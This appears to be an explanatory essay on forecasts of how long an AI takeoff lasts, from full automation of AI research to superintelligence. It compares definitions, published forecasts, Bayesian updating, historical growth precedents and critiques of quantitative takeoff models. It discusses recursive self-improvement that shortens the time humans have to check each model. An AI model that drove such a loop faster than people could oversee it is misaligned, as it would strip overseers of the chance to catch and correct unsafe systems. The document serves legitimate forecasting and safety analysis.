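# What evidence or model would change forecasts of how long AI takeoff lasts

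## What takeoff duration means

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that can do the work of human AI researchers to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has observed a takeoff, and published forecasts of its length range from a few months to more than a decade.

AI progress may speed up because of a feedback loop. A company that builds AI employs people to think of improvements, write code to test them, run experiments on large banks of computer chips and interpret the results. Once an AI model can do part of this work, the next model arrives sooner and can do a larger part, so its own successor arrives sooner still. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, describes this loop in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that made his group known, the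 loop takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

A loop of this kind can also be weak. Suppose that, with AI doing all the research, the efficiency of AI software first doubles in eight months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, four doublings take fifteen months. If every doubling takes eight months, four take thirty-two. If each takes 50% longer than the last, because good ideas get scarcer or the chips for experiments run short, four take sixty-five months. Two forecasters can therefore agree on everything up to the day AI takes over the research and still differ by a factor of about four on how long the next four doublings will take.

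The difference matters because people need time to notice that something has gone wrong and to act on it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez argues that each round of recursive self-improvement (RSI, another name for the loop) leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. She discusses an eleven-week investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent group that assesses AI capabilities and risks. An investigation of that length would take up 42% of a six-month takeoff, but only 4% of a five-year one.

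*AI 2027* has two endings. In the more hopeful one, the leading company slows down for a few months, using up its entire lead over its Chinese rival, and makes its AI safe in that time. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told the AXRP podcast that the team tried for a while to write a good ending for a world in which two or three months are not enough, but had trouble producing anything realistic.

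### Four definitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff of minutes, hours or days fast, one of months or years moderate, and one of decades or centuries slow. Most people in the current debate expect a moderate takeoff by those labels, whether they say eight months or eight years. However, "fast" now commonly means a year or less.

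Tom Davidson defined takeoff as an earlier period in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a threshold of 5% might reflect one isolated success, such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He values the starting point at about $10 trillion a year, which is 20% of the roughly $50 trillion paid for human labour out of world output of about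 $100 trillion. He preferred this period to Bostrom's because he thought there was more disagreement about the progress from weak but economically important AI to human-level AI.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output, which avoids having to judge how intelligent a machine is. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year doubling takes about twenty-three years. Davidson also considered an economic measure, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. He found it attractive because statisticians can measure it, but worried that AI capabilities might grow explosively while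 bottlenecks elsewhere kept output from following.

The AI Futures Project uses a chain of milestones, most of them framed as a choice that a company would make:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places this at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe a company that, if it had to choose between a research staff made up entirely of AI and the world's best human researchers working without AI, would choose the AI. Coding is one part of research; SAR also covers deciding which experiments are worth running.
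- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.
- **Superintelligence.** The project's model puts a number on "much better than the best humans". The gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

### One history, four answers

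A hypothetical timeline shows how much these definitions differ. In January 2030, AI can readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, and it improves steadily over the next six years. A leading company reaches Automated Coder in January 2036 and SAR in January 2037. By July 2037, AI can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, with enough copies running to replace them all. It is superintelligent in January 2038. World output grows by 19% a year from the start of 2034 to the end of 2037 and first doubles within one year in 2040.

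| Definition | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | July 2037 | January 2038 | 6 months |
| AI Futures Project, from SAR | January 2037 | January 2038 | 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, from Automated Coder | January 2036 | January 2038 | 2 years |
| Davidson | January 2030 | July 2037 | 7½ years |
| Christiano | four-year doubling, 2034–2037 | one-year doubling, 2040 | slow |

Someone reading only the top row would call this takeoff fast, while someone reading only the bottom two would call it slow, and both would have the facts right. Bostrom's interval and Davidson's don't overlap, because one begins in the month the other ends, so the first can be short even if the second is long.

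Christiano's test can also give a different result even if every date in AI research stays the same. Suppose regulators and cautious firms keep AI out of most workplaces, so that output grows by 4% a year until the end of 2039 and then doubles in 2040. The takeoff would count as fast because the delay in using AI prevented a four-year doubling from coming before the one-year doubling.

From here on, takeoff duration means the calendar time from full automation of AI research to superintelligence, except where a figure is given with its source's own endpoints. SAR marks the start. This definition excludes the adoption of AI in the wider economy and isolates the period when the feedback loop runs without human researchers, which is where forecasters disagree most. A company is unlikely to dismiss all its researchers to prove that it has reached SAR, so outsiders would have to infer the date.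 The change is also more gradual than a single date suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that self-improvement doesn't start at a fixed minute, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest. An uncertainty of three months about each endpoint makes little difference to a forecast of six years, but it could equal the whole length of a six-month forecast.

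### Duration is not timeline

In AI forecasting, a timeline is the date when some capability is forecast to arrive. Newspapers, and even specialists in conversation, confuse it with takeoff duration because people shorten their forecasts of both when they become alarmed.

Suppose a forecaster expects SAR in January 2032 and superintelligence in January 2034. She then learns that AI systems already write and debug code much better than she had thought, so she concludes that full automation of research is two years closer and moves SAR to January 2030. This evidence doesn't change her estimate of the time from SAR to superintelligence, so she moves superintelligence to January 2032 and the duration is still two years. To shorten it, she would need to learn something about the feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI, for instance that each improvement makes the next one quicker to find.

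Real forecasts show the same separation between when AI milestones arrive and how long takeoff lasts. In the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. We can't infer from that shift alone how long takeoff would last. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier arrival dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but their updated forecasting model had a somewhat slower takeoff. They had realised that a company must train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, and that the training takes time however clever the researchers are.

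Davidson's simulations for Open Philanthropy showed a strong relationship between when human-level AI arrives and how long takeoff lasts. If human-level AI is easier to build than people think, it arrives sooner and the remaining distance is probably shorter too. The same observation can therefore be evidence about both, but stronger evidence about one than the other. For example, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, counts the investigation of Anthropic as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence for accelerating progress after full automation.

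### The spread of published forecasts

Davidson's 2023 forecasts for Open Philanthropy are dated but remain among the most detailed. His median for AI's progress from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the general economy was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. When he counted only tasks in software and hardware research, the median rose to five years. The working definition is closer to a different period, from AI at the level of a human professional to superintelligence, for which the report gives only a best guess of less than a year. His main reason was that human-level AI would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

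*AI 2027* (2025) describes a takeoff at the short end of the range, with a year between automated coding and superintelligence. Takeoff is well under a year if measured between Bostrom's endpoints, since Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario as passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

By the end of 2025 the same group had become more cautious. Lifland then gave a 30% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than one year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. SAR comes between those two milestones, so his chances of getting from SAR to superintelligence within the same times must be at least as high. In August 2026 Lifland still forecast a faster takeoff than his model did, chiefly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.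 In most of his simulations, his colleague Brendan Halstead capped the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at ten, five or two years, because he thought automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research involves unavoidable delays that no one has thought to model. Lifland and colleagues make plain that these adjustments are judgements, and no measurement determines the numbers.

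The project's forecasts of November 2026, which followed METR's report on Anthropic, are mostly about dates. All the authors expect SAR to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI, an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, before 2028 at 35–65%. These forecasts also imply something about duration. SAR had not arrived when Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November, and TED-AI would also beat top experts at AI research, so even the least confident author gives at least a 35% chance that both milestones fall within the same fourteen months. Superintelligence would come some time after that.

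Other statements from that month can be mistaken for forecasts of takeoff duration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That year starts in late 2026 and includes any time still needed to reach full automation. Taken literally, her remark implies a takeoff of months, but she qualifies it with "naively", and the article adds that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested.

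Critics have given fewer numbers for duration, and several dispute the dates instead. Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project only about the timeline. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while they call it "likely", but he expects a company that has SAR to reach superintelligence quickly. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than the forecasts project, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, full automation is further off than the AI Futures Project believes, but that doesn't settle how long takeoff would last afterwards. Davidson comes closest to disputing the duration itself. He is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research, and writes that it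 "could still go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress much faster than it is today.

Most of these figures assume that nobody slows down on purpose, a condition often omitted when they are quoted. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues conceded that their written materials implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of them had been assuming none. They then settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the post containing them calls for one. Davidson stated the same condition for his guess that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year.

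The condition that development runs at full speed affects how forecasts can later be scored. Suppose a takeoff would have lasted ten months at full speed, but governments halt the work for two years partway through, so it takes thirty-four months. A forecaster who predicted ten months at full speed was right, and one who predicted three years because research gets harder was wrong, even though three years is close to the actual duration.

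## When evidence should move a forecast

A takeoff that runs at full speed could last less than a year (the "months" hypothesis) or a year or longer (the "years" hypothesis). An observation is evidence for "years" if it was more probable under "years" than under "months". The strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under "years" divided by its probability under "months". By Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies her old odds of "years" against "months" by this ratio to get her new odds.

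Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds on "years" and sees evidence that is four times as likely under "years" as under the alternative. Her odds become 4 to 1, so she should now put 80% on "years". If she had started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the same evidence would have taken her to 50%.

An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however striking it is. Suppose an AI model proves a famous mathematical conjecture. If people who expect takeoff to last months and people who expect it to last years would all have given a 30% chance of such a proof by now, the proof is no evidence about duration, though it may be excellent evidence about when full automation will arrive. It is easy to notice that rapid progress is likely if takeoff lasts months and forget to check whether it is also likely if takeoff lasts years.

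"Years" also covers several hypotheses, so even strong evidence against one of them often moves the forecast only modestly. A forecaster might give "months" and "years" even odds and have two equally weighty reasons for expecting "years": good ideas might get scarcer, or chips might run short. She then learns that good ideas are not getting scarcer. She thinks this finding was 80% likely under "months", 80% likely if chips are the obstacle and 20% likely if ideas are. Its probability under "years" as a whole is the average of the last two, 50%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.6 and her probability of "months" rises from 50% to 62%.

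### Conservation of expected evidence

Before seeing a result, a forecaster can work out what she would believe after each possible outcome. Conservation of expected evidence requires the average of those beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, to equal what she believes now. If a result would move her toward "months", its failure to appear must move her at least slightly toward "years".

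For example, an AI company might give its models six months to improve their own training methods without human help. A forecaster who thinks takeoff is equally likely to last months or years gives the models a 60% chance of succeeding if "months" is right and a 20% chance if "years" is right, so her overall probability of success is 40%. Success would raise her probability of "months" to 75%, and failure would lower it to 33%. Weighted by the chances of success and failure, these average to 50%, her current forecast.

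Seeing a result can move a forecast much more than not seeing it. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to a takeoff lasting months and 50% to one lasting years, and thinks a particular result is 10% likely under "months" and 1% likely under "years". Seeing the result would raise her probability of "months" to 91%, but not seeing it would only lower it to 48%. She should still make that small reduction if the result doesn't appear.

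A forecaster breaks the rule if she treats fast gains on AI tests as a sign of a short takeoff and then, when the gains slow, decides that companies must be hiding their best models. Either inference might be reasonable alone, but together they push her toward a takeoff of months whatever the tests show, so she could have moved there before seeing any results. She also needs to state in advance when she expects the gains, because without a deadline she can always say they are still coming.

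### How much a model should count

A mathematical model of takeoff can change a forecast even though it isn't an observation of a takeoff. Suppose a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that takeoff lasts years reads about a model that gives 90%. She might average the two figures, weighting the model's by how much she trusts it. A weight of one quarter would raise her forecast to 45% (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30), and a weight of three quarters would raise it to 75%. Two forecasters who both start at 30% and agree about every equation in the model can therefore end up 30 points apart because they trust it to different degrees.

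Averaging is a simplification. The model may rest on facts the forecaster already used to reach her 30%, so she would count them twice. Her trust in the model should also depend on its result, since a model that produces an absurd result is probably wrong. A more careful method is to treat the model's publication as the observation and estimate how likely it was under each hypothesis. If a modeller would arrive at a "years" model 60% of the time if takeoff lasts years and 20% of the time if it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the forecaster should move from 30% to 56%.

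If a modeller would have published the same headline number whatever the data showed, perhaps by adjusting the assumptions until the answer looked right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the number should not change the forecast. A new dataset or proof in the model might still be informative, but the reader has to judge it separately from that number.

### Two million years of economic growth

Some forecasters draw on earlier accelerations in growth. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models world output since two million BC as a sequence of periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has not fully reached. Each mode grew more than a hundred times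 as fast as the one before it. If a new mode brought a similar jump, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

A doubling time of two weeks describes growth after the change, whereas takeoff duration concerns the change itself, so this supports "months" less than it appears to. Hanson also modelled the change, combining an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). When *a* is large, output switches almost at once to the faster mode, and when *a* is close to zero, the two blend over a long period. The best-fit value of *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers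 for industry.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson described how another transition might go. If it were as gradual as the industrial one, the world economy would start to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. A transition like the one to farming would be more sudden. He put the length of the farming transition at a few millennia and the industrial one at a few centuries. If "a few" means three, we can scale both to today's doubling time of about fifteen years:

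| Past transition | Old doubling time | Length of transition | Same proportion of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 250,000 years | 3,000 years | about 2 months |
| Farming to industry | 900 years | 300 years | 5 years |

One precedent falls under "months" and the other under "years", so together they give a likelihood ratio close to 1. The endpoints also don't match, because Hanson measures from when economic growth visibly departs from normal, and a company might finish automating its research well before or after that.

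Hanson tested his model by refitting it to data up to 1900 and checking what it predicted for the next hundred years. A simpler version, a sum of four exponentials, predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35, and the actual factor was 37. His preferred version predicted 22, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. Forecasters deciding how far to trust the model should take this test seriously, including the worse result from his preferred version.

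The same history also fits a model with no separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assumed that the growth rate rises smoothly with world output *y*, in proportion to *y*ᴮ, apart from random shocks and depreciation. From data going back to 10,000 BC, he estimated *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output takes about two thirds as long as the last. If the model is extrapolated, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but he suggests that output may greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth could undermine something essential, such as natural resources, and cause the system to collapse.

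Output doubled in the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019. If we ignore the shocks and assume each doubling takes a third less time than the last, the next ones take about 13, 9, 6, 4, 3 and 2 years. This is a slow takeoff on Christiano's economic test, even though output reaches infinity in finite time. Infinite output therefore doesn't imply a takeoff of months, and neither do Hanson's two-week doublings.

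Recent history fits the curve less well. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post, lists doubling times for world output that fell from about 1,000 years to 15 by 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, dispute even the usual assumption of steady exponential growth. Across countries and periods, they find that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth falls over time. Their statistical comparison favours this additive pattern even when they start by giving it a low probability, so the likelihood ratio is large. This is evidence against simply extrapolating past growth to an explosion. But if AI did take over research, a takeoff of either months or years would break with the pattern, so the finding hardly helps to choose between them.

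All of this rests on weak data. Hanson's series has 54 points, and the economist Brad De Long inferred its output figures for most of history from population estimates. *Hyperbolic growth* also relies on De Long, so a forecaster who treats it and Hanson's paper as independent evidence counts much of the same data twice. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built such a growth model himself, doubted that "fancy math" offers more insight here than verbal debate. He also noted that if a model is just a curve plus an unspecified error, every curve fits. Such a model rules out no data, so a forecaster can't calculate a likelihood ratio for it.

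There is still a case for using history. Roodman cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge a case more accurately when they consider the record of similar cases as well as its details. He thinks disagreement between the two can expose a bad assumption, but he doesn't think the record should override everything else. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that past transitions are among the few concrete guides available. He says only a fool would confidently expect every past pattern to continue, but ignoring those patterns also seems foolish to him.

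### Sudden jumps in technology

A different historical record covers individual technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for cases where a technology leapt far ahead of its own trend. The researchers collected likely examples, such as the cotton gin, chose measures of progress for each and extrapolated the earlier trend. They then expressed any jump in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year until then and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

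The researchers examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress. There were 88 such jumps, from 63 events, though many stood out only against a noisy or patchy trend. Ten events produced a jump of at least a century that was also a clear break with the past. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons, which advanced explosive energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years at the previous pace. Chess program ratings had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

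AI Impacts describes its rates as a loose upper bound because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. The forecast also depends on which rate is used. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 0.5% over any five years, but such jumps accounted for 14% of total progress. Takeoff would cover an enormous amount of progress in a short time, so 14% is probably the better starting point for estimating the chance that it would come in one leap, though a forecaster could cite the same study for 0.5%.

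The size of a jump depends on what the observer expected. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that warship sizes had been following an accelerating curve, and that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. AI may well be on an accelerating curve too.

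The bigger difficulty is that a fast takeoff needn't contain any jumps. If superintelligence is ten years away at the old rate of progress, and AI then takes over the research and makes a year's worth of progress each month, the takeoff would be over in ten months. Each monthly measurement would be only eleven months ahead of what the old rate predicted from the previous one. That is far below the ten-year threshold, so AI Impacts would record smooth progress. The study is good evidence about whether technology advances in sudden jumps, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI takeoff would take months or years.

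Grace counted fifteen trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour each year until a jump in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour each year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a jump in some measure of AI research would be a reason to expect further fast progress. By conservation of expected evidence, each year without a jump would be a small reason to think fast progress less likely.

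### Where a forecast should start

Neither record comes from an AI takeoff, so both are more useful for setting a forecaster's starting odds than for changing them later. People who argue over the burden of proof are arguing about those starting odds.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts the best-known version of the argument, in which Paul Christiano takes gradual change as the default. He reasons that if someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still useful one last year. He also thinks history supports this, since British output followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. On this view, people who expect a sudden takeoff have to explain why AI would be different.

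Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI would improve extremely fast once it reached roughly human level, replies that a smooth curve can hide a sudden effect. The article gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes everything in society. Yudkowsky also doubts that the underlying progress would be smooth. He compares it to the nuclear bomb, which had no slightly worse version to serve as a warning, and to the step from chimpanzees to humans.

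The AI Impacts cases support part of each position. Aircraft improved gradually for years without affecting the record time for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 one could, and it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The jump was as sudden as Yudkowsky would expect, but many slightly worse aircraft had come before it. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump, the arrival of intercontinental missiles, by watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds. If takeoff has a threshold of this kind, measurements taken before AI reaches it may still help forecast it.

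Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep much of AI's early usefulness out of the economic figures, which would make a quiet economy weaker evidence both for and against his view. Suppose the economy would stay quiet 95% of the time before a sudden takeoff and 20% of the time before a gradual one. A quiet economy would then favour a sudden takeoff by almost five to one. But if regulators would hold AI back in either case, raising the chance of a quiet economy before a gradual takeoff to 60%, the ratio would drop to about 1.6.

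The argument that self-improvement would make AI takeoff fast carries some weight, because none of the ships, bridges or explosives that AI Impacts studied took over the design of its successor. But similar feedback has been slow before. In Roodman's account, economic growth and innovation reinforced each other, and it still took thousands of years to get from farming to industry. To forecast how fast the feedback in AI research would be, researchers need to measure how much further progress each improvement produces.

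Roodman argues that standard economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which appears in the usual models only when economists assume it. A sceptic who treats today's pace as the default and asks others to justify any departure from it is therefore also making an assumption that needs defending.

It helps to replace "burden of proof" with the strength of evidence needed to bring a forecaster to even odds. Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. He would reach even odds after seeing evidence twice as likely if takeoff is fast than if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who starts at 5% would need a ratio of 19. They can argue about which starting point is more reasonable, but neither is entitled to demand proof before changing their forecast at all.

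### Waiting for measurements

Arguments with many steps deserve much less weight in a forecast than their supporters give them, but still some. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 33% chance that all of them are. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, describes a common view that would exclude most of the arguments discussed here. It holds that beliefs about transformative technology should rest on solid evidence, such as clear empirical trends, and not on hunches or fragile arguments with many steps. Schubert has some sympathy with this view.

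Schubert concludes that caution is no longer a reason to forecast distant dates for human-level AI. He points to the growing length of tasks that AI can complete and the money that customers now pay for it, and he argues that the burden of proof is on people who expect that revenue growth to slow dramatically. His argument is about timelines, but cautious forecasters face a harder problem with takeoff duration, because nobody can measure it until the takeoff has ended.

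If only direct measurements counted as evidence, forecasters would keep their starting estimates, whether they gave a takeoff lasting months a 20% chance or an 80% chance. People who say they are waiting for measurements usually keep planning as if they had years. That plan relies on a forecast too, but they don't hold it to the standard they apply to other people's forecasts. For example, a government that delays its preparations until it has measured a short takeoff is assuming that takeoff will be long.

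Measurements also need an argument connecting them to takeoff duration. METR can time how long people take to do tasks that an AI model completes, and a company can measure how much of its code AI writes. Before either number can change a forecast, someone has to explain why it would be higher if takeoff were going to last eight months than if it were going to last eight years.

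## Why takeoff models have not settled the question

A mathematical model of takeoff can connect a measurement to a duration. It starts from quantities people can measure or estimate, such as the growth of computing power, and calculates how fast AI would improve once it took over AI research. Forecasters published four such detailed models between 2023 and 2025, but these produce different results and have persuaded few people who did not already agree with their makers.

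A model has a strong claim on a reader's forecast if it meets five standards:

- Its conclusion comes from data and not from the choice of equation.
- The conclusion survives plausible changes to the inputs.
- The model reproduces the past.
- It makes predictions that could turn out wrong.
- Outsiders can check it.

All four models meet the last two standards better than the first two. They also do better on the date when AI takes over research than on what happens afterwards.

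### What the models calculate

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. He measures the distance in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. His best guess is that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them. He estimates that effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years with human researchers alone, so covering the distance would take about eight years.

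Davidson then lets AI do part of the research. If AI automates half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. Automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). Because the AIs can far outnumber the people they replace, the multiple could be as high as 1/(1 − *x*)³ on his best guess. Automating three quarters of research would make it 4 to 64 times faster. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more tasks, and the simulation repeats the calculation until AI can do everything. Davidson ran it many times, drawing the inputs at random from plausible ranges. AI took a median of 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy, and less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs.

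GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, also estimates how much compute AI needs and automates more tasks as compute grows. It models investment in more detail. Automated work earns income, investors spend some of it on new chip factories, and the extra chips allow more automation. GATE uses this to project how the economy changes over time. With its median inputs, AI becomes able to do all human cognitive work in 2034, but the projection has no later milestone that corresponds to superintelligence.

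The takeoff forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in 2025 divides the path to superintelligence into milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineer but far faster and in many copies. For each step after that, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, and how much AI would multiply the pace of research at the start and end of the step. If people would need ten years for a step, and the multiplier climbed from 5 to 25 by equal percentages along the way, the step would take about a year. In the *AI 2027* scenario, all the steps together take about a year.

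The same group replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. It tracks two research skills, coding and "research taste", which is the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Once AI can do all the coding, the number of chips available for experiments increasingly limits progress. Further acceleration then depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get scarce. With Lifland's inputs, 26% of simulations went from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% did so within three years. Some went from SAR to superintelligence in only months. In others, the feedback loop weakened and superintelligence was delayed until more chips were available.

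### Conclusions built into the equations

A modeller's choice of equation can determine much of the forecast before anyone chooses the numbers. Davidson's code, for example, calculates the compute that AI needs for every share of tasks from two inputs, the requirement for all tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20% of them. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times as much compute as she thought, but keeps her estimate for 20% of tasks. The code then lowers the requirement for automating the first 5% of tasks to about a twelfth of its previous value, although she has learnt nothing new about those tasks. As a result, investors in the simulation notice AI's potential about two and a half years earlier.

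This affects duration as well as dates. With those inputs, takeoff lasts about 8.6 years in the original code and 11 years if the requirements for the easy tasks stay unchanged. Davidson defends the original code by arguing that the two ranges probably go together, because if tasks above the 20% mark are close to each other in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. That is a reasonable guess, but a user who changes only the inputs on the screen would never see that it changes the length of takeoff by more than two years.

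A missing input can also determine the result. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that he found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from his model unless training AGI would take at least 10³⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.) But the model leaves out training data, which Davidson lists as a limitation. AI might learn the easiest fifth of tasks from plentiful text and then run short of examples for the rest, so that takeoff lasts fifteen years even though the compute requirement is modest. Because the model cannot represent a data shortage, its results are not evidence against this scenario.

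Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Davidson's work before he published it. One of them, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, compares the project to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer thought the report was close to the best anyone could do with this kind of analysis, but warned that its equations might be completely wrong.

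One of the reviewer's examples is that Davidson multiplies hardware by software, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient is worth the same in a small training run as in a huge one. The reviewer cited measurements showing that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over the older LSTM design as scale increased. The compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer rose as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute. If that trend held from the training runs of the time up to Davidson's estimate for AGI, which is a trillion times larger, this one advance would be worth about 150 times more than his method assumes. Three such advances would be worth several million times more. AGI would come sooner, and takeoff might be shorter too, since it would happen at the scale where better algorithms help most.

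The same reviewer argued that delays could have the opposite effect. For progress to keep accelerating without limit, the time between inventing an improvement and using it has to shrink toward zero. If every generation of AI needs at least two months of training, ten generations need at least twenty months, however skilled the researchers are. This criticism concerns how long takeoff lasts, and it seems correct. In 2026, when Lifland's group began simulating the training of each new model, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its simulations.

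Davidson responded to such criticisms by adjusting his forecast by eye, to allow for sudden advances that the model can't represent and delays that it ignores. His 10th percentile for the length of takeoff fell from 0.8 years to 0.3, and his 90th rose from 12.5 years to 20. The adjustment was probably right, but his forecast at both extremes, which matter most in the argument over whether takeoff will last months or years, now rests more on his judgement than on his equations.

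The best-known criticism of a choice of curve is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. It examines only the model that forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. That model extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long people take to do it. In the version titotal criticised most, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

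The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Each had three parameters, and they fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months at that date.

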